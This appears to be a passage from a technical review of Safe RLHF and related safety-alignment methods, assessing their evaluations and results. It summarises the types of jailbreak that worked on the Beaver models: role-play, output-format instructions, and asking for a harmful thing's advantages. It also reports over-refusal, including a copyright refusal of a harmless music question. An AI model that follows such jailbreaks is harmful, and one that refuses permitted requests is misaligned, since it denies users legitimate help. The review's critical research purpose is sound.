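RePO's advantage is harder to interpret. Peng and colleagues used the same cost model to train the models and to score them, which favours whichever method fits that cost model most closely, although GPT-4o's verdicts also favoured RePO. Beaver-v1 came from a different training run with different settings. Peng and colleagues treat the comparison with Safe RLHF as a test of the $\max(C,0)$ step alone, but on Llama-3.2-3B they also gave RePO a learning rate 2.5 times as high and scaled its reward term down to a twentieth. They list no such scaling for Safe RLHF. Some of the gain in safety could come from these choices.

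A more controlled experiment gives better evidence that compensation happens. Peng and colleagues trained Alpaca-7B on three sets of prompts, on which the model's average cost started above, near or below the limit, and repeated each run with five random seeds. In the last training steps under an average-cost limit, about a third of the responses in each batch of 128 were still unsafe, compared with a few under RePO. When average cost started below the limit, nearly half of the responses were unsafe, and training with the limit did not make the model safer.

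RePO has its own weaknesses. The theorem that its objective is equivalent to the strict goal of no harmful responses requires a weight that can grow without bound, but the experiments capped it at 15 or 80. RePO also depends more than an average-cost limit does on where the cost model's zero falls, which comes from the safety labels. If harmless answers score slightly above zero, an average-cost limit can tolerate the error, while RePO penalises each one.

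### Confidence that the average is under the limit

Training estimates the language model's average cost from a sample, so the true average may be over the limit even when the estimate is under it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with a method called HC-RLHF. During training, the estimated average plus a safety margin has to stay under the limit, and the margin is wider when costs vary more. The finished model then answers held-out prompts, and a statistical test computes an upper bound on its average cost. If the bound is over the limit, the method returns "No Solution Found" instead of a model.

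The method guarantees at most a chosen probability $\delta$ of returning a model whose true average cost exceeds the limit. This assumes that the average cost over the held-back test prompts follows a normal distribution, which is reasonable for a large sample, and that users' prompts resemble the test prompts. The second assumption is much less likely to hold, since people who want harmful answers will look for unusual prompts. Because the guarantee covers only the average, low costs on some prompts can still offset high costs on others.

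In 30 trials with $\delta=0.1$ and a small model, Qwen2-1.5B, HC-RLHF never returned a model that exceeded the cost limit. If the real failure rate were 10%, there would be only about a 4% chance of no failures in 30 trials, so this result fits the guarantee well. But the paper reports no matching trials for Safe RLHF, which might also have passed. In single runs on Llama-3.2-3B, both methods met limits of 0, −4 and −7, but only HC-RLHF met −9 and −12. GPT-4 compared the two models' answers to 100 prompts and rated HC-RLHF's more harmless in 46 cases and Safe RLHF's in 29.

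HC-RLHF can guarantee with high confidence that the average cost is below zero, but that doesn't show that most responses are safe. Chittepu and colleagues trained their cost model only on comparisons, without safety labels, so a cost of zero doesn't necessarily mark the border between safe and harmful responses.

### Limits on the costliest responses

Compensation also occurs outside language models. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (2026) examined 38 training runs on simulated navigation tasks and found that agents could meet a limit on average cost even when a small fraction of episodes far exceeded it. One way to measure this is conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average cost of the worst few per cent of cases.

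*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to language models with a method called RAD. RAD ranks the new model's responses and a reference model's responses separately by cost, then compares the costs at each rank. Ideally, the new model's cost is no higher at any rank, which would mean it has no more responses above any given cost level than the reference model. RAD adds up the improvements across ranks and requires the total to reach a set amount. Developers can give more weight to the costliest ranks.

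The sum counts the ranks that improved and ignores those that got worse. Suppose the reference model's costs at four ranks are −5, −5, 5 and 5, and the new model's are −30, −30, 20 and 20. The improvements average 12.5 across the four ranks, with the two that got worse counted as zero. This meets the requirement of 10 used in the experiments, even though the worst responses became much more harmful. Average cost fell by only 5, so the model would have failed an equivalent limit on average cost. Without extra weight on the costliest ranks, RAD's requirement is therefore looser than the limit it replaces. The paper's guarantee of lower risk holds in full only if no rank gets worse, which Chittepu and colleagues say is typically close to true by the end of training.

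Putting the weight on the highest-cost ranks closes most of this gap, and the experimental results are consistent with this. The experiments used a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, trained with seven weightings and three random seeds each. By the cost model's own scores, 93% of the Safe RLHF model's responses were safe, compared with 92% for unweighted RAD and 97% for the CVaR-weighted version. On HarmBench, an outside set of prompts designed to provoke harmful answers, unweighted RAD was about level with Safe RLHF when judged by GPT-4o-mini (38.0% wins, 39.8% losses). The CVaR version won 28.6% and lost 24.9%, a difference well within the variation between seeds, and its helpfulness score from the reward model was lower than Safe RLHF's. A gentler weighting that rises exponentially towards the highest-cost responses did better, with 28.0% wins and 19.9% losses at about the same helpfulness.

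## Three rounds on Alpaca-7B, and how far the results hold

Dai and colleagues ran the procedure three times, starting each round from the model the previous one had produced. The newest model wrote three to six responses to each prompt for the annotators to judge. Each round took about two weeks of annotation and a week of quality control. Annotation cost about $70,000 in total, or roughly 74 cents for each of the 95,158 response pairs, and training equipment cost about $120,000.

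### New prompts and new attacks

The researchers changed the mix of prompts at the start of each round.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model that wrote the responses | Alpaca-7B | Beaver-v1 | Beaver-v2 |
| Prompts unrelated to safety | 1,448 | 1,480 | 1,501 |
| Safety prompts, already solved | 379 | 1,449 | 2,471 |
| Safety prompts, unsolved | 3,491 | 1,500 | 942 |
| Red-team prompts | 0 | 464 | 636 |
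| Pairs with two safe responses | 12,811 | 18,786 | 27,639 |
| Pairs with one safe, one harmful | 4,837 | 5,398 | 3,688 |
| Pairs with two harmful responses | 13,687 | 6,339 | 1,973 |

Each column describes the model before that round's training. Both responses were harmful in 44% of the pairs from Alpaca-7B, 21% from Beaver-v1 and 6% from Beaver-v2. The models were clearly getting safer, but the prompts changed too. Unsolved safety prompts, presumably those that still drew harmful responses, fell from 66% of the prompts to 17%. That drop partly reflects the models' progress, so it's hard to say how much of the improvement came from easier prompts.

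The red-team prompts came from researchers who deliberately tried to provoke harmful responses. In the preprint, Dai and colleagues explain that the model could by then handle most of the public safety prompts, so they wrote new ones to keep the mix balanced. They did this only before the second and third rounds. The successful attacks fell into four types:

- The model mixed a refusal with harmful material. When a researcher asked for the ideal murder weapon, Beaver-v1 refused at the start and the end but compared knives and guns in between.
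- The prompt asked the model to play a role or imagine a situation, and the model stayed in character.
- The prompt asked for the advantages of something harmful.
- The prompt gave detailed instructions about the output, such as the exact opening words or a Python program, and the model followed them into a harmful answer.

Dai and colleagues see the mixed refusals as a halfway stage in learning to be both helpful and harmless. They attribute the other three types to language models' general tendency to follow instructions.

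Some of these attacks are debatable. One prompt asked for the advantages of restricting access to education. Beaver-v2 replied that selective admission can maintain standards and reduce crowding, which the researchers counted as a successful attack. Beaver-v3 refused the same request. A student preparing for a debate could reasonably want Beaver-v2's answer, so training on such prompts may teach a model to refuse too much.

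### Beaver-v3 against Alpaca-7B

For the main evaluation, human judges and GPT-4 compared two models' responses to the same prompt, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. The group turned the results into Elo scores, which are ratings fitted to pairwise wins and losses. On the usual scale, a model with a lead of $\Delta$ points has an expected win rate of

$$\frac{1}{1+10^{-\Delta/400}}$$

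The paper doesn't state its scale, so the win rates below assume this one.

| Quality | Judge | Beaver-v3's lead over Alpaca-7B | Expected win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | Humans | 363.86 | 89% |
| Helpfulness | GPT-4 | 244.91 | 80% |
| Harmlessness | Humans | 237.98 | 80% |
| Harmlessness | GPT-4 | 268.31 | 82% |

Crowdworkers also labelled the responses as safe or harmful. They marked 53.08% of Alpaca-7B's responses as harmful, compared with 2.45% of Beaver-v3's. This fits the harmlessness scores fairly well. If a safe response always beat a harmful one and each model won half of the remaining comparisons, Beaver-v3 would win about 75% of the time, not far below the 80% from human judges.

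As measured by the unified reward and cost models, the first two rounds mainly reduced cost, and the third mainly raised reward while keeping most responses harmless. Dai and colleagues attribute this shift to the changing weight on cost, although the third round also used new data and new scoring models.

### Helpfulness on mostly risky prompts

The test set combined prompts written for the 14 harm categories, prompts from public datasets, and 10% of the prompts from each red-teaming phase. These were largely safety prompts, so the helpfulness scores mostly reflect which responses to risky questions the judges preferred. They are much weaker evidence of helpfulness on everyday requests, such as recipes or homework.

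Beaver-v3's large lead on helpfulness is also surprising for a test like this. The annotation guide for the training data told people to ignore law and morality when ranking helpfulness, so a refusal should usually lose to an answer that does what the user asked. Perhaps the judges gave credit for detail, since Beaver-v3's refusals often include a full paragraph of advice and legal facts. They may also have used a different standard from the annotators. Separate scores for harmful and harmless prompts would help settle this, but the paper gives only combined scores.

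GPT-4's instructions did not fully separate helpfulness from harmlessness either. The helpfulness prompt listed respectful and professional language among its criteria and contained no instruction to ignore ethics. The harmlessness prompt had GPT-4 look for "more helpful information" once a response was safe. A polite, informative refusal could therefore score well on both.

The red-team prompts in the test set probably favour Beaver-v3 over the two earlier Beavers, because researchers wrote them to attack those earlier models and then trained the next model on prompts from the same red-teaming. Dai and colleagues state that they kept the public test prompts out of training, but they don't say this about the red-team prompts. If some red-team prompts were used in both training and testing, the 2.45% harmful-response rate would be too low an estimate for new attacks.

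Checkpoint selection is a smaller problem. The group picked promising checkpoints with a small human evaluation and a unified scoring model, then ran the full human and GPT-4 tests only on those. Beaver-v3's good scores from the unified models are therefore weak evidence, because the same kind of score helped select it. (The final unified models can't have been used to select Beaver-v1 or v2, since they were trained on responses from both.) The human and GPT-4 results are more convincing, and the gaps are too large for checkpoint selection to explain.

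Dai and colleagues did not measure how often the Beavers refuse harmless questions, or whether they kept Alpaca-7B's general abilities. The method also covers only single-turn conversations, so the tests don't show how the models respond to a user who keeps asking after a refusal.

The results also don't show how much of the improvement came from Safe RLHF itself. The comparisons with other training methods covered only one round, while Beaver-v3 had three rounds of fresh labels and two rounds of red-teaming. Dai and colleagues credit red-teaming with making the models more harmless. A proper control would give ordinary RLHF three rounds with the same prompts and the same amount of human labelling, which might well have closed part of the gap.

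### The released models on ordinary questions

Other researchers have since tested Safe RLHF on ordinary questions, though mostly while promoting their own methods. Wachi, Tran and colleagues (2024), in *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization*, used the released Beaver models, which avoids the risk of testing a badly trained copy. In early experiments, GPT-4 rated Beaver-v2 as more helpful than they thought it was. They suspected that safe models get inflated helpfulness scores when the same risky prompts are used to measure both helpfulness and harmlessness. They therefore measured helpfulness on 129 ordinary prompts from AlpacaEval, a public test set for assistants, and harmlessness on 83 red-team prompts from the Safe RLHF study.

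With GPT-4 as the judge, Beaver-v1 beat Alpaca-7B 59.6% of the time on helpfulness and 69.2% on harmlessness. With so few prompts, the standard errors are about 4 and 5 points, so the gain in helpfulness is probably real but modest. This is some of the best outside evidence that Safe RLHF can improve both qualities, because the helpfulness prompts were harmless and the comparison came from researchers working on rival methods, who had no reason to favor it. These figures cover only Beaver-v1, while the headline Elo results are for Beaver-v3.

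Wachi and colleagues' own method, SACPO, uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. SACPO applies DPO first to the helpfulness rankings and then to the harmlessness rankings, or in the reverse order. Wachi and colleagues say they trained it under the same conditions as Beaver-v1, and the two steps took about two hours in total. The table shows win rates against Alpaca-7B.

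| Model | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Beaver-v1 | 59.6% | 69.2% |
| DPO on helpfulness only | 79.2% | 49.0% |
| DPO on harmlessness only | 60.5% | 81.1% |
| SACPO, helpfulness then harmlessness | 68.5% | 80.5% |
| SACPO, averaged with the helpfulness-only model | 76.4% | 76.8% |

The SACPO rows show two of the stronger settings out of many, so they look somewhat better than a setting chosen in advance would. The harmlessness-only model matched Beaver-v1 on ordinary helpfulness without using any helpfulness rankings. This may be because the harmlessness guide favours informative answers among safe ones, so the harmlessness rankings also teach some helpfulness.

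Wachi and colleagues report a different problem with Beaver-v2 and v3, which both often refused ordinary questions. When asked for some cool music from the 1920s, Beaver-v2 declined because of "copyright restrictions", then suggested looking on YouTube and Spotify. Beaver-v1 listed songs, and Beaver-v3 gave the same genres and musicians as Alpaca-7B. Their paper gives no refusal rate, so it is unclear how often the models refused, but the original evaluation could not detect this kind of failure.

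Wachi and colleagues' samples also show that a safe response can be poor. To a question about doxing (publishing someone's private information), Beaver-v3 began the same refusal four times before the text broke off. The original training runs sampled responses with a repetition penalty. If Wachi and colleagues left it out, that could explain some of the looping.

### Newer starting models

Liang, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors*, retrained Safe RLHF on three newer models and compared it with their own method. Their method trains one model to prefer helpful responses and another to prefer unhelpful ones, then subtracts the second model's parameters from the first's to get a "preference vector". It makes another vector for harmlessness and adds both to the starting model. GPT-4o rated the responses from 1 to 10, with helpfulness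 first and harmlessness second.

| Starting model | Safe RLHF | Preference vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 5.36 / 7.48 | 5.64 / 7.89 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.94 / 8.44 | 6.09 / 8.04 |
| Mistral-7B | 3.40 / 8.47 | 4.97 / 7.36 |

Safe RLHF came close to the rival method on both Llama models but did badly on helpfulness with Mistral-7B. The training settings may partly explain this. Liang and colleagues made one pass through the prompts instead of three or four. They also set the penalty for drifting from the reference model at 0.02 instead of 0.1, and a weaker penalty makes reward hacking easier.

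Student volunteers also ranked responses from four methods. Safe RLHF won 31.8% of its comparisons on helpfulness and 55.0% on harmlessness, while preference vectors won 77.5% and 52.2%. The volunteers seem to have found Safe RLHF's answers much less useful than those from preference vectors, and about as safe. But these win rates are against other trained models, so they don't measure whether Safe RLHF made its starting model less helpful.

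GPT-4o scored refusal from 0 (none) to 1 (complete) in answers to 817 harmless factual questions from TruthfulQA. On Llama-3.1-8B, Safe RLHF averaged 0.212 and preference vectors 0.101. Over-optimising the fitted scores with PPO seems more likely than the cost limit to be the main cause of Safe RLHF's higher score. Reward Soup, which uses PPO to train separate models for helpfulness and harmlessness and then averages them, has no cost limit and still scored 0.189. When Liang and colleagues built their preference vectors with PPO instead of DPO, the score rose from 0.101 to 0.698, and they also suspect over-optimisation.

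### A drop in helpfulness, but few refusals

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) also retrained Safe RLHF in *SafeDPO*, starting from a version of Alpaca-7B that they had fine-tuned further on the PKU-SafeRLHF data. Their rival method, SafeDPO, changes the preference pairs before applying DPO. It swaps the two responses if the more helpful one is harmful and the other is safe, and drops the pair if both are harmful.

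Five annotators rated two responses from each model to 100 test questions. Kim and colleagues also used GPT-5.1 to judge the models' responses to XSTest, which contains harmful prompts and harmless ones that sound alarming. They counted partial refusals of harmless prompts as refusals.

| Model | Human safety score | Human helpfulness score | Harmless XSTest prompts refused | Harmful XSTest prompts handled safely |
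|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.430 | 0.868 | – | – |
| Safe RLHF | 0.932 | 0.497 | 3.2% | 84.5% |
| SafeDPO | 0.943 | 0.499 | 12.4% | 100% |

The human ratings agree well with the original results on safety but contradict them on helpfulness, placing Safe RLHF far below its starting model. Kim and colleagues explain that both safety methods concentrate on safe responses to unsafe questions, which makes them less helpful, and that their annotators judged helpfulness by different criteria from those in the original dataset. If a harmful answer counts as helpful, some loss of helpfulness is unavoidable and even desirable. The claim that Safe RLHF improves both qualities therefore depends heavily on what "helpful" means for a dangerous request, though the result doesn't show that the method makes a model worse at ordinary tasks.

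Safe RLHF did better on XSTest, refusing only 8 of the 250 harmless prompts, while SafeDPO refused 31. This seems to conflict with the refusals Wachi and colleagues saw, but the models were different. Beaver-v2 and v3 had gone through extra rounds, with red-teaming and a stricter nominal cost limit, and any of these could have made them more cautious. XSTest also tests for refusals triggered by alarming words, and a question about 1920s music contains no such words. The evidence so far suggests that over-refusal depends heavily on the training run, and nobody in these studies measured its rate in the released Beaver-v3.

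### Beaver's scoring models as judges

Other researchers have used the unified reward and cost models to evaluate their own methods. Liang and colleagues scored their models with both, and Kim and colleagues were still doing so in their 2026 conference paper. The original GPT-4 prompts have also been reused. Wachi and colleagues made small changes to the output format but kept an error that turned the hate speech category into "Hate Speech, Offensive Crime, Theft". Kim and colleagues kept the 0-to-10 harmlessness scale and the original cut-off, which counts a score above 5 as harmless.

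Papers that use the same judge models are easier to compare, but they also share those models' errors. The unified models ranked responses less accurately than the models from the individual rounds, and many of the methods they score were trained on data from the same group. Their rankings can also differ from those of other judges. On Llama-3.2-3B, the unified cost model rated Safe RLHF as more harmless than preference vectors, while GPT-4o rated it as less harmless.

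Automated scores can differ even more from human ratings. Kim and colleagues rescaled the unified reward model's scores so that their starting model got 0 and a model trained only for helpfulness got 10. SafeDPO got 4.86, a clear improvement, but human annotators rated it far less helpful than the starting model. GPT-4 also rated SafeDPO highly on helpfulness. Kim and colleagues warn that GPT-4 may favour safer answers even when asked only about helpfulness, much as Wachi and colleagues had suspected two years earlier.
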